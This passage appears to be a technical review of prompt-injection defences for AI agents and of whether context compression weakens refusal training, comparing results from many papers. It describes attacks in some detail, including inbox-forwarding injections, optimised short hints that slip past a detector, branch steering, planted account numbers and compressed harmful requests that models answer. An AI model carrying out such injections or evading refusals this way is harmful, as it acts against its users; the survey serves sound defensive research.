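Write *θ* for the main model's weights and Δ(*s*) for the changes that the encoder makes from instruction *s*. When the email contains an injection, the system computes

*f*_{*θ*+Δ(*s*)}(*x̃*).

The attacker can't change Δ(*s*), but *x̃* still contains the full order to forward the inbox. If the original weights make the model follow text that looks like an instruction, adding Δ(*s*) gives it a task but doesn't stop it from following such text. Protecting the user's instruction from tampering doesn't help much, because the attacker doesn't need to change it.

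HINT might resist some injections by accident. Its version of T5 had no earlier training in following instructions, and in one training setup the main model received only the task's input while the hypernetwork received the instruction, so little in that training taught the main model to obey its input. But the same encoder weights process instructions and data, and the decoder receives both together, so an order in an email could be encoded much like a real instruction. Only an injection test could settle this. A company adding a hypernetwork today would probably start with a model that already follows instructions, and would lose this possible advantage.

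### Jatmo removes the habit of obeying

*Jatmo* (Piet, Alrashed and colleagues, 2023) also puts the instruction into the weights, but its main model starts as a base model, which has learned only to continue text, not to follow instructions. Jatmo trains this model to do a single task.

For an instruction *P*, such as "Summarise these reviews", they collected harmless inputs *D*ᵢ and had GPT-3.5-Turbo produce the outputs *R*ᵢ = *M*(*P* + *D*ᵢ). They then trained the base model *F* so that *F*(*D*ᵢ) = *R*ᵢ. When the trained model is in use, the application sends it only the data, and its training never required it to find a task in its input.

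Piet and colleagues tested Jatmo models on seven tasks, including translation, summarising news and detecting toxic comments. With 400 training examples per task, the models' quality stayed within 2% of GPT-3.5-Turbo's. The team took ten injections from a public competition, chosen for their success against GPT-3.5-Turbo, and wrote three more for each task. The best attacks succeeded 87% of the time on average against GPT-3.5-Turbo but less than 0.5% of the time against the Jatmo models, where only two of 23,400 injected inputs worked.

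The test counted an attack as successful only if the model printed "HACKED" and nothing else. Piet and colleagues read the outputs for one task and found that this rule had missed four partial successes among 3,900, so it barely changed the result. A more serious gap is that no program searched for attacks on the Jatmo models themselves.

The protection also makes the system much less flexible. Every instruction needs its own model, which is feasible for a company that repeatedly summarises reviews but not for an assistant whose user asks for something new each time. The sender can still put false statements in the data, and a Jatmo model would summarise them faithfully.

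Newer base models may not suit this approach as well. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov et al., 2025) tested how often models, including base models, carry out short instructions. The base version of Llama 2 7B did so 21.8% of the time, but base Qwen2.5 7B did so 77.4% of the time, more often than it did after the researchers' own instruction training. One likely reason is that newer pretraining data contains many instructions followed by answers. Training on one task might still suppress the ability to follow instructions, but developers can no longer assume that a base model lacks it.

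### ASIDE rotates the data

Zverev and colleagues wanted to keep a general model but make data look different from instructions. Normally, the word "forward" has the same initial vector in the user's request and in the sender's email. In ASIDE, the software that assembles the prompt labels each token as instruction or data, and the model rotates the vectors of data tokens by 90 degrees:

(*x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃, *x*₄, …) → (−*x*₂, *x*₁, −*x*₄, *x*₃, …).

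The rotation preserves all the information and adds no new parameters. The sender can't undo it by typing special markers, because the application sets the labels. The model then learns to read rotated text as material to work on through ordinary instruction training, with about 52,000 examples and no attacks.

The main test inserts a short, unrelated instruction into either the task instruction or the data. A model gets a high separation score if it carries out the inserted instruction when it appears in the task instruction but not when it appears in the data. Each table cell gives the result for an ordinary model, then for ASIDE. The ordinary models also had special markers around the data and a prompt explaining which part was which. The last column covers injections hidden in emails, web pages, tables and texts to summarise.

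| Model | Separation score | Instructions carried out | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 68.7% → 81.0% | 38.8% → 39.1% | 19.0% → 4.8% |
| Llama 2 13B | 67.3% → 80.9% | 60.3% → 61.9% | 15.8% → 3.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41.8% → 64.1% | 71.7% → 72.6% | 18.3% → 14.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 45.3% → 71.4% | 58.9% → 66.3% | 10.2% → 2.8% |

ASIDE improved separation on all four models with no loss in this measure of utility. On Mistral 7B, separation rose by 44.1 points, but the share of instructions carried out fell from 45.0% to 25.3%.

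Labelling text as data helps only if the model uses the label. Zverev and colleagues also tested ISE, an older method that adds a learned vector to every data token instead of rotating it. With either method, a simple classifier could perfectly distinguish instructions from data at the input. But with ISE, this distinction mostly disappeared in later layers, and the separation score did not consistently improve (on Qwen3 it fell to 34.7%). With ASIDE, the distinction lasted longer and affected behaviour. When Zverev and colleagues removed the rotation from the injected words alone, the model followed them almost twice as often.

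Some attacks still worked very well. In one, the sender imitates the application's format, adds a fake answer and then gives a new instruction. When this text appeared both before and after the data, the attack succeeded 84.1% of the time against Llama 3.1 8B with ASIDE and 85.1% without ASIDE. All of these attacks were fixed in advance, so the results don't show how well ASIDE would resist a program that optimises attacks against the rotated model.

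A later study, *Heads of Security* (Shilov, Yang and colleagues, 2026), found that ASIDE made agents much less useful. It adapted ASIDE to GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. Three of ASIDE's inventors took part, so this was not a hostile test. ASIDE cut the attack success rate on the short inserted instructions from 71.3% to 8.7%. But on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents use tools for jobs such as paying bills, the model completed only 9.5% of tasks when nobody was attacking it, compared with 66.3% without ASIDE. The attack success rate there was 0%, but this is weak evidence of protection because the model rarely managed to call a tool.

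Training alone doesn't explain this failure. With a lighter training method, Shilov and colleagues' model completed 64.2% of the tasks without the rotation and 8.4% with it. The model also had trouble understanding rotated emails. Its summaries used words from the real messages but invented the content around them. Longer training with tool use might fix this, since the original model had learned only from unrotated text.

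*Semantic Overlays* (2026) reports better results from annotating text in a different way, without changing the model's weights. Under ASIDE's test protocol, the separation score rose from 23.3% to 97.2%, and the model carried out no fewer instructions. On a set of direct injections from an online game, attack success fell from 50.9% to 8.5%. These tests also used fixed collections of prompts.

### DefensiveTokens add a few vectors

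Developers who don't want to change the model can add learned vectors to its input instead. In *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) placed five such vectors before the whole prompt and changed nothing else. The vectors resemble gist tokens but don't replace the instruction, which the model still receives in full. They only make the model less likely to follow instructions in the data.

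Write *t* for the five vectors, *x* for the prompt and *y* for the desired answer. Training adjusts only *t* to minimise

−log *p*(*y* | *t*, *x*).

Half of the training prompts contain an injection, and in those cases *y* is the answer to the user's real instruction. Chen and colleagues had the undefended model write the answers, which helps preserve its normal style. The trained vectors are about 100 times larger than those of ordinary tokens, so no typed text could have the same effect. A developer can add them for risky tasks and leave them out otherwise.

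Each cell in the table gives the result without DefensiveTokens, then with them. The fixed attacks are the strongest of three handwritten types, and the optimised ones come from the gradient-based program GCG, adapted to the DefensiveTokens. The win rate, measured with no attack present, is how often a judge model preferred the tested model's answer to GPT-4 Turbo's.

| Model | Fixed attacks that succeed | Optimised attacks that succeed | Win rate |
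|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 51.4% → 0.5% | 94.7% → 37.5% | 26.5% → 27.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.2% → 0.5% | 96.2% → 24.6% | 29.1% → 28.5% |
| Falcon3 7B | 84.6% → 4.8% | 94.2% → 59.4% | 30.7% → 29.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 93.3% → 1.0% | 95.7% → 73.6% | 32.7% → 34.2% |

Against fixed attacks, five vectors did nearly as well as retraining the model. On the largest benchmark, with 31,000 examples, these attacks succeeded 0.24% of the time on average. Optimised attacks still succeeded about half the time on average, and nearly three quarters of the time on Qwen. Qwen resisted fixed attacks better than Falcon did but resisted optimised attacks less well, so a developer who looked only at fixed attacks would misjudge which model was better protected against optimised ones.

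Retraining the weights protected some models better against optimised attacks, but not others. With SecAlign, which trains a model to prefer answers that ignore injections, the optimised attack GCG succeeded 1.0% of the time on Llama 3.1 but 81.7% of the time on Falcon. On a benchmark of agents calling tools, DefensiveTokens cut the average attack success rate to about a fifth. Qwen again did worst, with its rate falling from 23.5% to 15.8%.

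These results suggest a way to make compressed prompts safer. Shopify's gist tokens are also learned input vectors for a frozen model, so its engineers could train them on conversations containing injections as well. The vectors might then encode the instructions and give the model some resistance to injection, though that resistance would come from the added examples.

### Paying less attention to the data

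Shilov and colleagues developed their own defence, which reduces the data's influence inside the attention mechanism. It is roughly the reverse of a gist mask, which hides the instruction and leaves the data visible. Each layer has many attention heads, which calculate separate sets of weights, and the method multiplies the weight of token *j* in the update of token *i* by a learned gate:

weight of *j* ∝ σ(*g*) exp(*q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ / √*d*).

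The gate σ(*g*) lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the head and on whether the token is trusted, untrusted or part of the prompt's formatting. For GPT-OSS-20B, training adjusts only 18,432 parameters, using pairs of answers in which the better one follows the user and the worse one follows an injected instruction.

The heads need different gates because the model uses attention both to understand the data and to follow instructions in it. When Shilov and colleagues reduced the weight of untrusted tokens to about a tenth in every head, attack success on AgentDojo fell from 23.8% to 1.5%, but the agent completed 50.8% of its tasks under attack. With learned gates, attack success was 1.1% and the agent completed 59.6% of its tasks. Most of the learned gates reduced attention to untrusted text, but some increased it.

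The gates also did well against adaptive attacks. Shilov and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write injections. The strongest attacker succeeded 97% of the time against ordinary GPT-OSS-20B, 85% with SecAlign and 10% with the gates. For Llama-3.3-70B, the figures were 99%, 82% and 1%. An attacker with access to the model's weights could still succeed, but needed about three times as much computation to reach a 50% success rate. With no attack present, the gates reduced the share of tasks that Llama-3.3-70B completed on one agent benchmark from 33.7% to 18.3%.

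The rotation, the DefensiveTokens and the gates resist injection to the extent that the model learns to give data less authority. They do this with the full instruction in place, without compressing anything.

### Are instructions and data inseparable?

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, argue that training can never make a standard model perfectly safe from injection. Their theorem covers systems with three properties:

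- Instructions and data pass through the same embeddings and the same layers.
- Nothing in the design permanently keeps their effects apart.
- The model's privileged decisions, such as refusing a request or calling a tool, come from those shared layers.

They define a security property called Semantic-Faithful Control. Let *Y*(*s*, *u*) be the probabilities of the model's privileged decisions, given a trusted instruction *s* and an untrusted text *u*. The property requires

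*Y*(*s*, *u*) = *Y*(*s*, *u*′)

whenever *u* and *u*′ have the same meaning for the task. Rewording an email, or encoding it differently, should never change whether the assistant sends mail.

The proof begins with the problem of telling where a piece of text came from. If trusted and untrusted sources are equally likely, the lowest possible error rate is

½(1 − TV),

where TV, the total variation distance, is 1 if the two sources never produce the same representation and 0 if they produce the same ones equally often. At the input, the token "send" has the same vector in an instruction and in an email, so some errors are unavoidable. For deeper layers, where the vectors also reflect context, Pant and colleagues assume that the representations still overlap.

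They then point out that untrusted text has to influence the answer through attention, because otherwise the model couldn't summarise an email. Finally, the same message can be worded and encoded in a practically unlimited number of ways, and training covers only finitely many of them. They conclude that no defence inside the shared layers can guarantee the property.

This is sound as a claim about guarantees, because correct behaviour on a finite set of examples doesn't prove correct behaviour on every wording unless something in the design enforces it. But Pant and colleagues also claim that perfect control is impossible, which doesn't follow. In the last step of the proof, they go from saying that a defence can't guarantee equal behaviour on an untested wording to saying that the behaviour is unequal, when it could still be equal without a guarantee.

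Satisfying Semantic-Faithful Control is also different from resisting prompt injection. An assistant that forwards the inbox whenever an email asks it to, however the request is worded, treats all paraphrases alike and so satisfies the property. Another assistant could violate the property without obeying any injection, for example by refusing a harmless email only when it is in an unusual encoding. The theorem therefore doesn't directly establish the paper's conclusion about injection.

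The measurements provide only limited support for the assumption about deeper layers. Pant and colleagues measured the statistical distance between Llama 3.1 8B's internal states for system prompts and those for ordinary user messages. The distance was 0.61 at the input, 0.91 at layer 8 and 0.76 at layer 31. They interpret values below 1 as overlap, but two completely separate groups can have a distance of 0.76 by this measure. Zverev and colleagues found that a simple classifier could reliably distinguish instructions from data in ordinary models after several layers. Pant and colleagues also tried five attack techniques on two models. Both refused every harmful request, although the length and tone of their answers changed.

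The theorem doesn't apply to systems that process trusted and untrusted text in separate encoders, if the two interact only through a constrained interface. HINT doesn't qualify, because its encoders share weights and its decoder freely combines their outputs. Pant and colleagues cite ASIDE as an early example of the separation they want, but ASIDE's rotation only identifies each token's source. The rotated email still influences every decision through attention, and the model still learns how to treat it from a finite set of examples. The attack that succeeded 84.1% of the time shows that a reliable label guarantees little.

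Separate encoding can still make the source of a text easier to identify. Passing instructions and data through the same compressor cannot increase the total variation distance between them. Pant and colleagues make this point about storing a model's internal states with fewer bits. Compressing only the instruction avoids this limit because the two kinds of text then go through different transformations. But to guarantee that the system won't follow the email's order to forward the inbox, the designer also has to restrict how the email can affect the decision to send mail, for instance by giving the component that reads the email no access to the tool that sends it.

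## What happens when untrusted content must pass through a narrow channel?

A designer can also leave the instruction uncompressed and use two models, one that reads the email and a privileged one that can send mail, with a limit on what the first can pass to the second. In some designs the privileged model receives nothing from the email. Others allow a number or a yes-or-no answer, and the least strict allow a short note in ordinary language.

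### Names in place of text

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed the design that most later ones build on. A privileged model talks to the user and can use tools. A quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. Between them sits a controller, which is ordinary software. If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the system works as follows:

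1. The privileged model asks the controller to fetch the email and store it under a name, such as $VAR1.
2. The privileged model asks for a summary of $VAR1. The controller puts the real text in place of the name and sends the request to the quarantined model.
3. The controller stores the summary as $VAR2 and tells the privileged model only that it is ready.
4. The privileged model asks the controller to show $VAR2 to the user.

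The privileged model never receives any of the email's text, so a hidden instruction can't reach it. Willison allows the quarantined model one exception. It may sort a text into one of a fixed set of categories, and the controller may pass on the category after checking that it is in the set. This is the eight-label channel described earlier.

Willison called the solution "pretty bad". It makes software more complicated and assistants less pleasant to use, and a single programming mistake that leaks untrusted text to the privileged model would undo the protection. The summary can also contain a message aimed at the user, such as a request to copy private data into a website.

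The pattern has another weakness, which researchers at Google DeepMind pointed out in 2025. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) gives the example of a user who wants to send Bob a document and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The quarantined model has to find the address, and an attacker who can edit the notes can make it return a different one. The privileged model then sends the document to the attacker, even though it follows the right plan and never reads the notes.

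DeepMind's system, CaMeL, checks where each value came from. Before the system reads any untrusted text, the privileged model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter runs the program and tracks which sources each value came from. If the address came from the notes, the interpreter can refuse to send the document there or ask the user to approve sending it. Somebody has to write and maintain the rules for when to block an action or ask for approval, and users who see many approval requests tend to approve everything.

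CaMeL blocks nearly all attacks, but agents complete far fewer tasks with it than without a defence, at least when they use small models. In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) tested it on 15 open-weight models, 13 of which had 12 billion parameters or fewer. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of tool-using agents, attacks succeeded in only 20 of 13,935 runs, and 17 of those were on one model. With no attack present, agents completed 24.9% of tasks with CaMeL and 59.4% without a defence, and CaMeL increased token use from 28,000 to 94,000 per run. Many of the models had trouble writing working programs. With one model, 68% of runs ended without a program that the interpreter could execute.

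In Xu and colleagues' own system, ordinary code allows an action only if its recipient, amount or other target appears in the user's request, and the model doesn't need to write a program. None of the attacks succeeded across the same number of runs. The agents completed 29.0% of tasks under attack, about the same as with CaMeL (27.2%) and well below the 50.2% they completed with no defense. When a recipient appears only in an email, the system asks the user to confirm it. The test counted those cases as failures, and they made up about a tenth of all failures. Most failures came from poor planning by the small models.

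Stronger planners would still face a conflict that *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) describes. Its planner also commits to a complete plan before any tool runs. With a strict rule that untrusted data can't drive a sensitive action, attack success on AgentDojo fell to zero, but utility fell from 53.0% to 29.0%. Utility fell mainly because many legitimate tasks require such data. To pay an invoice, for example, an agent needs the account number printed on it, so a rule that blocks untrusted account numbers stops honest payments along with fraudulent ones.

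### Yes, no or a number

Sometimes the privileged model can't choose its next step without knowing something about the untrusted text. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, call such tasks data dependent. One of their examples is checking the last three emails for a meeting invitation and creating a calendar event if there is one. Their system, FIDES, asks a quarantined model whether the emails contain an invitation and lets the privileged model see only the yes-or-no answer. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the details into a variable, which the privileged model passes to the calendar without reading it.

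FIDES ranks types of answer by how much information they can carry, from yes-or-no answers to choices from a fixed list to free text. A developer can then allow a calendar entry to depend on a yes-or-no answer from an untrusted email but not on a sentence from it. The sender has at most one bit of influence over whether to create the event, although the details in the variable can still be false.

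Costa and colleagues left these restricted answers out of their AgentDojo tests because most of its tasks don't need them. They count 5% of its office tasks as data dependent, but about 43% of its tasks in the messaging service Slack and 44% of its banking tasks.

Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) tested restricted answers in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*. They built three agents in which the quarantined model can pass only integers, decimal numbers, yes-or-no values and choices from a fixed list to the privileged model. Each result gives the figure for an undefended agent first, then for the protected one.

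| Task | What the privileged agent receives | Tasks completed | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | Two scores from 0 to 10 for each customer review | 21.8% → 22.4% | 31.7% → 0% |
| Scheduling | A list of proposed time slots | 90.0% → 91.0% | 63.0% → 0% |
| Fixing software bugs | The type of bug, with file and line numbers | 68.3% → 45.0% | 98.9% → 0% |

A typed channel lost no useful information where the useful content was already a score or a time. Bug reports do lose information, because they explain in words what went wrong and what should have happened. Hiding the report in a variable wouldn't help, since the agent has to reason about the bug to repair it. Jacob and colleagues recovered some of the lost information with an extra step. A planning agent that sees only the typed fields writes three repair plans, and a quarantined judge that has read the report returns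 the number of the best one. They needed a good deal of trial and error on a separate set of bugs to find fields that worked, and a new task would need new fields.

Restricting the type doesn't by itself make the channel narrow. An integer with enough digits can encode any text, and so can a long list of small integers. Jacob and colleagues limit the length of lists for this reason.

Typed values can also mislead. An attacker who controls the quarantined model can make it score a good product at zero. The shopping agent reduces this risk by using the median score, so one hostile review among several has little effect. But a single false answer can still misdirect an agent whose next step depends on it. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) found this with agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. The planner writes a program in advance with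 about 40 branches, compared with about four in a typical AgentDojo plan. At each branch, quarantined models check the screen and answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a cookie notice is visible.

An attacker can't add steps to this program but can choose among the steps it already contains, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. They disguised an advertisement as a cookie notice, so the agent clicked it and went to a malicious site. A one-bit channel limits how many options an attacker has, but the worst one can still be harmful. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about covert messages between strategic agents. The design also kept at most 57% of the performance of frontier models on a standard set of computer tasks.

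### Twin Agent's short hints

*Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, July 2026) was designed to recover the utility that typed channels lose on open-ended work. It allows ordinary language through the channel but limits each message to 100 or 200 characters. Three of its authors, including Hu and Jacob, had also worked on the typed design.

The system consists of two almost identical agents. In the software version, the Explore Agent reads the bug report, which anyone on the internet might have written, but nothing it does takes effect. The Safe Agent can run commands and change the code but can't read the report. At each step, the following happens:

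1. The Explore Agent reads the report and everything the Safe Agent has done so far.
2. It works out what it would do next and whether the Safe Agent has enough information to do the same. If not, it writes a hint of at most 100 characters, which should contain only facts from the report.
3. A detector, which is a language model with a short prompt, checks the hint for signs of an injection and blocks it if it finds any.
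4. The Safe Agent reads the hint, along with a standing warning that hints are untrusted background information, and runs one command.
5. Both agents see the output, and the cycle repeats.

Hu and colleagues express the aim as a formula. Write *T* for the trusted information, *U* for the untrusted text and *I*ₜ for the Safe Agent's history up to step *t*. An undefended agent would choose the action *π*(*T*, *U*, *I*ₜ). The Safe Agent, *π*ₛ, has only the hint *H*ₜ in place of *U*. The Explore Agent should find the hint that minimises

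*D*( *π*ₛ(*T*, *H*ₜ, *I*ₜ), *π*(*T*, *U*, *I*ₜ) ), with length(*H*ₜ) ≤ *b*,

where *D* measures how much the two actions differ and *b* is the budget. No training or search optimises this formula. The Explore Agent's prompt simply asks for hints of this kind.

If the undefended agent obeys an injection, then the best hint, on a literal reading of the formula, is the one that makes the Safe Agent obey it too. Only the limit *b* counteracts this flaw. The goal in *RAISED* doesn't have the flaw because it compares a defended model with one that never saw the injection.

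The hints can be short because the Explore Agent has the Safe Agent's information and doesn't need to repeat it. Suppose a bug report runs to 2,000 characters and includes a software version, an error message, steps to reproduce the fault and the expected result. Anyone who summarises it once, in advance, must guess which details will matter. After the Safe Agent has found the faulty function by itself, it may need only "an empty list should return 0, not an error", which takes 43 characters. At many steps it needs no hint. Hu and colleagues took the idea from video compression, where software predicts each frame from earlier ones and stores only the difference.

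The budget applies to each hint separately, though, so over 30 steps the Safe Agent could receive 3,000 characters, more than the whole report in this example. Hu and colleagues don't compare their hints with a single summary of the same total length, so their results don't show how much of the benefit comes from sending only what is missing.

In most tests, Twin Agent completed about as many tasks as an undefended agent while stopping nearly all the fixed attacks. The software test used 232 real bugs from SWE-bench Lite, with an added instruction to delete a file or write a code into one.

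| Test and model | Agent | Tasks completed | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software bugs, GPT-5.2 | Undefended | 61.2% | 97.0% |
| | No communication | 0% | 0% |
| | Twin Agent | 62.5% | 0% |
| AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Undefended | 61.9% | 41.5% |
| | CaMeL | 30.9% | 0% |
| | Twin Agent | 62.9% | 0.1% |
| Customer records and finance, GPT-5.2 | Undefended | 95.0% | 10.0% |
| | Twin Agent | 95.0% | 3.3% |
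| Customer records and finance, Gemini 3.5 Flash | Undefended | 96.7% | 26.7% |
| | Twin Agent | 93.3% | 3.3% |

The gains in utility, three bugs out of 232 and one AgentDojo task out of 97, are too small to mean much. The AgentDojo average also conceals a loss on Slack tasks, where Twin Agent completed 66.7%, down from 90.5%, or five fewer out of 21. It completed six more tasks across the other three areas. To save computation, Hu and colleagues gave CaMeL three attempts to write each program instead of the usual ten, which lowered its score from about 35%.

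The typed channel is a more informative comparison than no communication, because an agent that can't see the bug report and receives no hints can't know which bug to fix. Jacob and colleagues tested a typed channel with the same model, GPT-5.2, on 180 bugs from the same collection. Their agent's completion rate was 23 percentage points lower than an undefended agent's, while Twin Agent had no drop. The two tests used different selections of bugs and somewhat different agents, but the gap is large enough that free text probably carries information that bug types and line numbers miss.

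Twin Agent has to run two models at every step. With budgets of 50 and 100 characters, it cost about twice as much per bug as the undefended agent.

### How much protection comes from the length limit?

Harmful orders are often short. A command to delete a named file takes about 15 characters, and "forward the inbox" with an address takes perhaps 40, so a 100-character limit stops neither. Hu and colleagues recognise this, but they assume that a short message can't persuade a frontier model to carry out such an order, because successful attacks on the newest models tend to be long.

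Their baseline counts against this assumption. The orders they added to the bug reports were only about 120 to 140 characters long, and the undefended GPT-5.2 agent carried them out 97% of the time. Those orders arrived inside a document that the agent was supposed to act on. The Safe Agent runs on the same model but gets its information in a field marked as untrusted, with a warning and a detector. Where an order appears, and what the model has been told about that place, seems to matter at least as much as the order's length.

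The fixed attacks were also a poor test of the limit, because they were written for an ordinary agent and gave the Explore Agent no reason to pass them on. Hu and colleagues therefore built an adaptive attack. They used PAIR, the program that revises an attack after each failure, to search for hints of at most 100 characters that would get past the detector and make the Safe Agent act. PAIR had the detector's exact prompt. They then added text to the bug reports telling the Explore Agent to copy one of these hints word for word, and it did so every time. An attacker can therefore control the Explore Agent completely, as was assumed in the design.

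In full runs, the attack succeeded on 11 of the 232 bugs, or 4.7%. The detector missed at least one malicious hint in 57 runs, and the attack succeeded in 19% of those. The length limit was in force throughout, so much of the difference between 19% and 4.7% is probably due to the detector. In the failure that Hu and colleagues describe, the hint was phrased as a symptom of a bug and contained no instruction. The Safe Agent investigated it, then made the change the attacker wanted. A detector that looks for instructions will have trouble catching such a hint.

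When Hu and colleagues reran the 11 successful attacks five times each, none worked again. They conclude that success was largely a matter of chance. This is plausible, but an attacker who can file many bug reports gets many chances. If each report had an independent 4.7% chance of success, an attacker would have about even odds of succeeding at least once in 15 reports. Because of the cost, Hu and colleagues did not test attacks that adapt over several turns. An attacker might spread a story over several harmless-looking hints, and a limit on each hint would do little to prevent this.

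To measure the effect of the length limit, the researchers varied it from 50 to 200 characters and also removed it. Longer hints improved utility and made attacks more successful, as their theory predicts. But they measured utility on only 20 bugs, so each bug counts for five percentage points, and with a success rate near 60%, chance alone could move a result by about 20 points either way. The security test checked only the Safe Agent's next action after a single malicious hint. By that measure, the attack at 100 characters had a 0% success rate, compared with 4.7% in full runs. The results therefore support the direction of the effect but don't show how much safety is lost by going from 100 characters to 200.

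A further experiment removed the warning and the detector separately. Each improved security, and using both gave the best results. Since this holds at a given message length, security doesn't depend on the budget alone. An advantage of the budget over ChannelGuard's gates is that it limits every hint, including those the detector wrongly approves, while the gates forward a text in full once it passes.

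The design depends on how well the Safe Agent's model resists a short, deceptive message. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made over 271,000 attempts against 13 models. Every model was vulnerable, with attack success rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. The attackers had no 100-character limit, so the results don't directly test Hu and colleagues' assumption, but they suggest it will hold better for some models than others. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that a security design should make no assumption about the model's resistance. By that standard, CaMeL and the typed channels offer a guarantee about which actions an attacker can trigger, but Twin Agent doesn't, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge.

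Twin Agent also leaves open some routes for attack that don't depend on persuasion. In the software version, the Safe Agent reads the code and the output of its commands directly, so an order hidden in a source file would reach it at full length. A hint can also be false without containing an instruction. If an invoice gives the attacker's account number, the Explore Agent can mistake it for the right one and pass it on in well under 100 characters, and the Safe Agent can then pay the attacker. A length limit can't stop that payment because the correct account number would be just as long, but CaMeL can because its interpreter tracks where the number came from.

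## Does compression preserve refusals and safety rules?

A chat model usually refuses to help with a crime because its developer trained it to. A company's own rules, such as a ban on emailing outsiders, often exist only as text in the model's context. Compression can weaken both protections. It can turn a harmful request into a form the model never learned to refuse, and it can delete the company's rules from the context.

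### Harmful requests in vector form

In *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?*, Nguyen and Lin (2026) used two soft compressors, the In-context Autoencoder (ICAE) and ARC-Encoder, to encode a user's entire request. The main model, which already had refusal training, received only the resulting vectors.

For their main test, Nguyen and Lin had language models write 312 harmless and 312 harmful prompts. These included 140 pairs on the same topic with different intentions, such as how the police detect fraud and how to commit it. Half of the prompts went into building a remedy, which left 156 harmful ones for testing. Nguyen and Lin also used two public collections, HarmBench and AdvBench, and had another language model judge which answers were refusals. Each cell gives the share of harmful requests refused as text, then as vectors:

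| Model and compressor | Nguyen and Lin's prompts | HarmBench | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.2, ICAE | 62.8% → 10.9% | 57.5% → 16.5% | 62.7% → 20.4% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3, ARC-Encoder | 20.5% → 9.0% | 28.5% → 23.5% | 42.9% → 31.5% |
| Llama 2 7B, ICAE | 97.4% → 85.9% | 99.0% → 77.0% | 99.6% → 91.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ARC-Encoder | 96.2% → 36.5% | 84.0% → 47.5% | 93.5% → 70.2% |

All 12 comparisons show a drop, though its size varies a lot and chance might explain the smallest one. The models still understood what users wanted. When asked about effective ways to blackmail someone, Llama 3.1 refused the text version but answered the compressed version with a list of general strategies.

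Nguyen and Lin blame a mismatch in how the models and encoders learn. Developers train the models to refuse harmful requests written in words. They train the encoders to preserve a text's content, but don't reward them for producing vectors that also trigger a refusal.

To look for this effect inside the models, Nguyen and Lin used a finding from 2024 that refusal in many chat models depends largely on one direction in their internal activations. Adding this direction makes a model refuse more, and removing it makes the model comply. For each layer *ℓ*, they took the activation **h**(*x*) at the last token of an uncompressed prompt *x* and fitted a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict whether the model would refuse:

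*ŷ*(*x*) = σ(**w** · **h**(*x*) + *b*).

The fitted weights **w** give the refusal direction, and **w** · **h**(*x*) measures how strongly a prompt activates it. Harmful prompts that the models refused when given as text had high values at every layer. After ICAE compression, the average value became negative, close to the values for prompts that the models answer.

This result is weaker evidence than it looks. The value fell sharply in both ICAE models, but Llama 2 still refused 85.9% of the compressed prompts. If the probe had measured what drives refusal, Llama 2 should have refused very few. Nguyen and Lin fitted the probe only on text prompts, so it may be inaccurate on the unfamiliar activations that memory vectors produce.

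### Memory Steering

Nguyen and Lin's remedy, Memory Steering, changes the compressed vectors before the main model receives them. They encoded each training prompt twice, once unchanged and once with a note saying that it violated the model's safety guidelines. The average difference at memory slot *k* gives a steering vector **Δ**ₖ. A small classifier then estimates the probability *p*ₖ that the slot encodes something harmful, and the system replaces the slot's vector **m**ₖ with

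**m**ₖ + *α* *p*ₖ **Δ**ₖ,

where *α* sets the strength. The table shows how often the models refused harmful requests:

| Model and test | Text | ICAE | ICAE, *α* = 1 | ICAE, *α* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.2, HarmBench | 57.5% | 16.5% | 39.5% | 57.5% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2, AdvBench | 62.7% | 20.4% | 67.3% | 81.2% |
| Llama 2 7B, HarmBench | 99.0% | 77.0% | 94.0% | 97.5% |
| Llama 2 7B, AdvBench | 99.6% | 91.0% | 99.6% | 100% |

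Steering also made the models, especially Llama 2, refuse many harmless prompts when used without the classifier, but almost none when used with it. On 156 harmless prompts at the highest strength, a judge model preferred Llama 2's steered answer 31 times and its unsteered answer 32 times, with no difference in the other 93. Steering changed many answers without making them worse on average. Much of the method's precision comes from the classifier, which is in effect a filter for harmful requests that must be trained on labelled examples. Memory Steering also requires a fixed number of slots, so it doesn't work with ARC-Encoder, the compressor that caused Llama 3.1's large losses.

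### How far the refusal results extend

The tested models have at most 8 billion parameters and date from 2023 and 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence about frontier models. The set-up is also unusual, as Nguyen and Lin acknowledge. They compressed the whole request to isolate the effect, whereas most systems compress a long document and leave the user's question as text.

ARC-Encoder's encoders were made for base models, so Nguyen and Lin trained them for another 500 steps on a general instruction dataset to make them work with chat models. If few of those examples contained refusals, this extra training could itself have taught the encoders to produce vectors that make the chat model more likely to answer. But it can't explain the ICAE results, because the ICAE encoders were already made for the chat models.

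Lack of space may not be the cause either. The ICAE that Ge and colleagues described uses 128 memory slots, while a one-sentence request has perhaps 15 tokens. If the released encoders work the same way, the compressed request was longer than the original, and the models stopped refusing because the request's form had changed. More slots wouldn't fix that, but different training might. Mu and colleagues' gist objective trains vectors to reproduce the model's answers to the full text, so it would also train them to reproduce refusals if the training data contained harmful requests.

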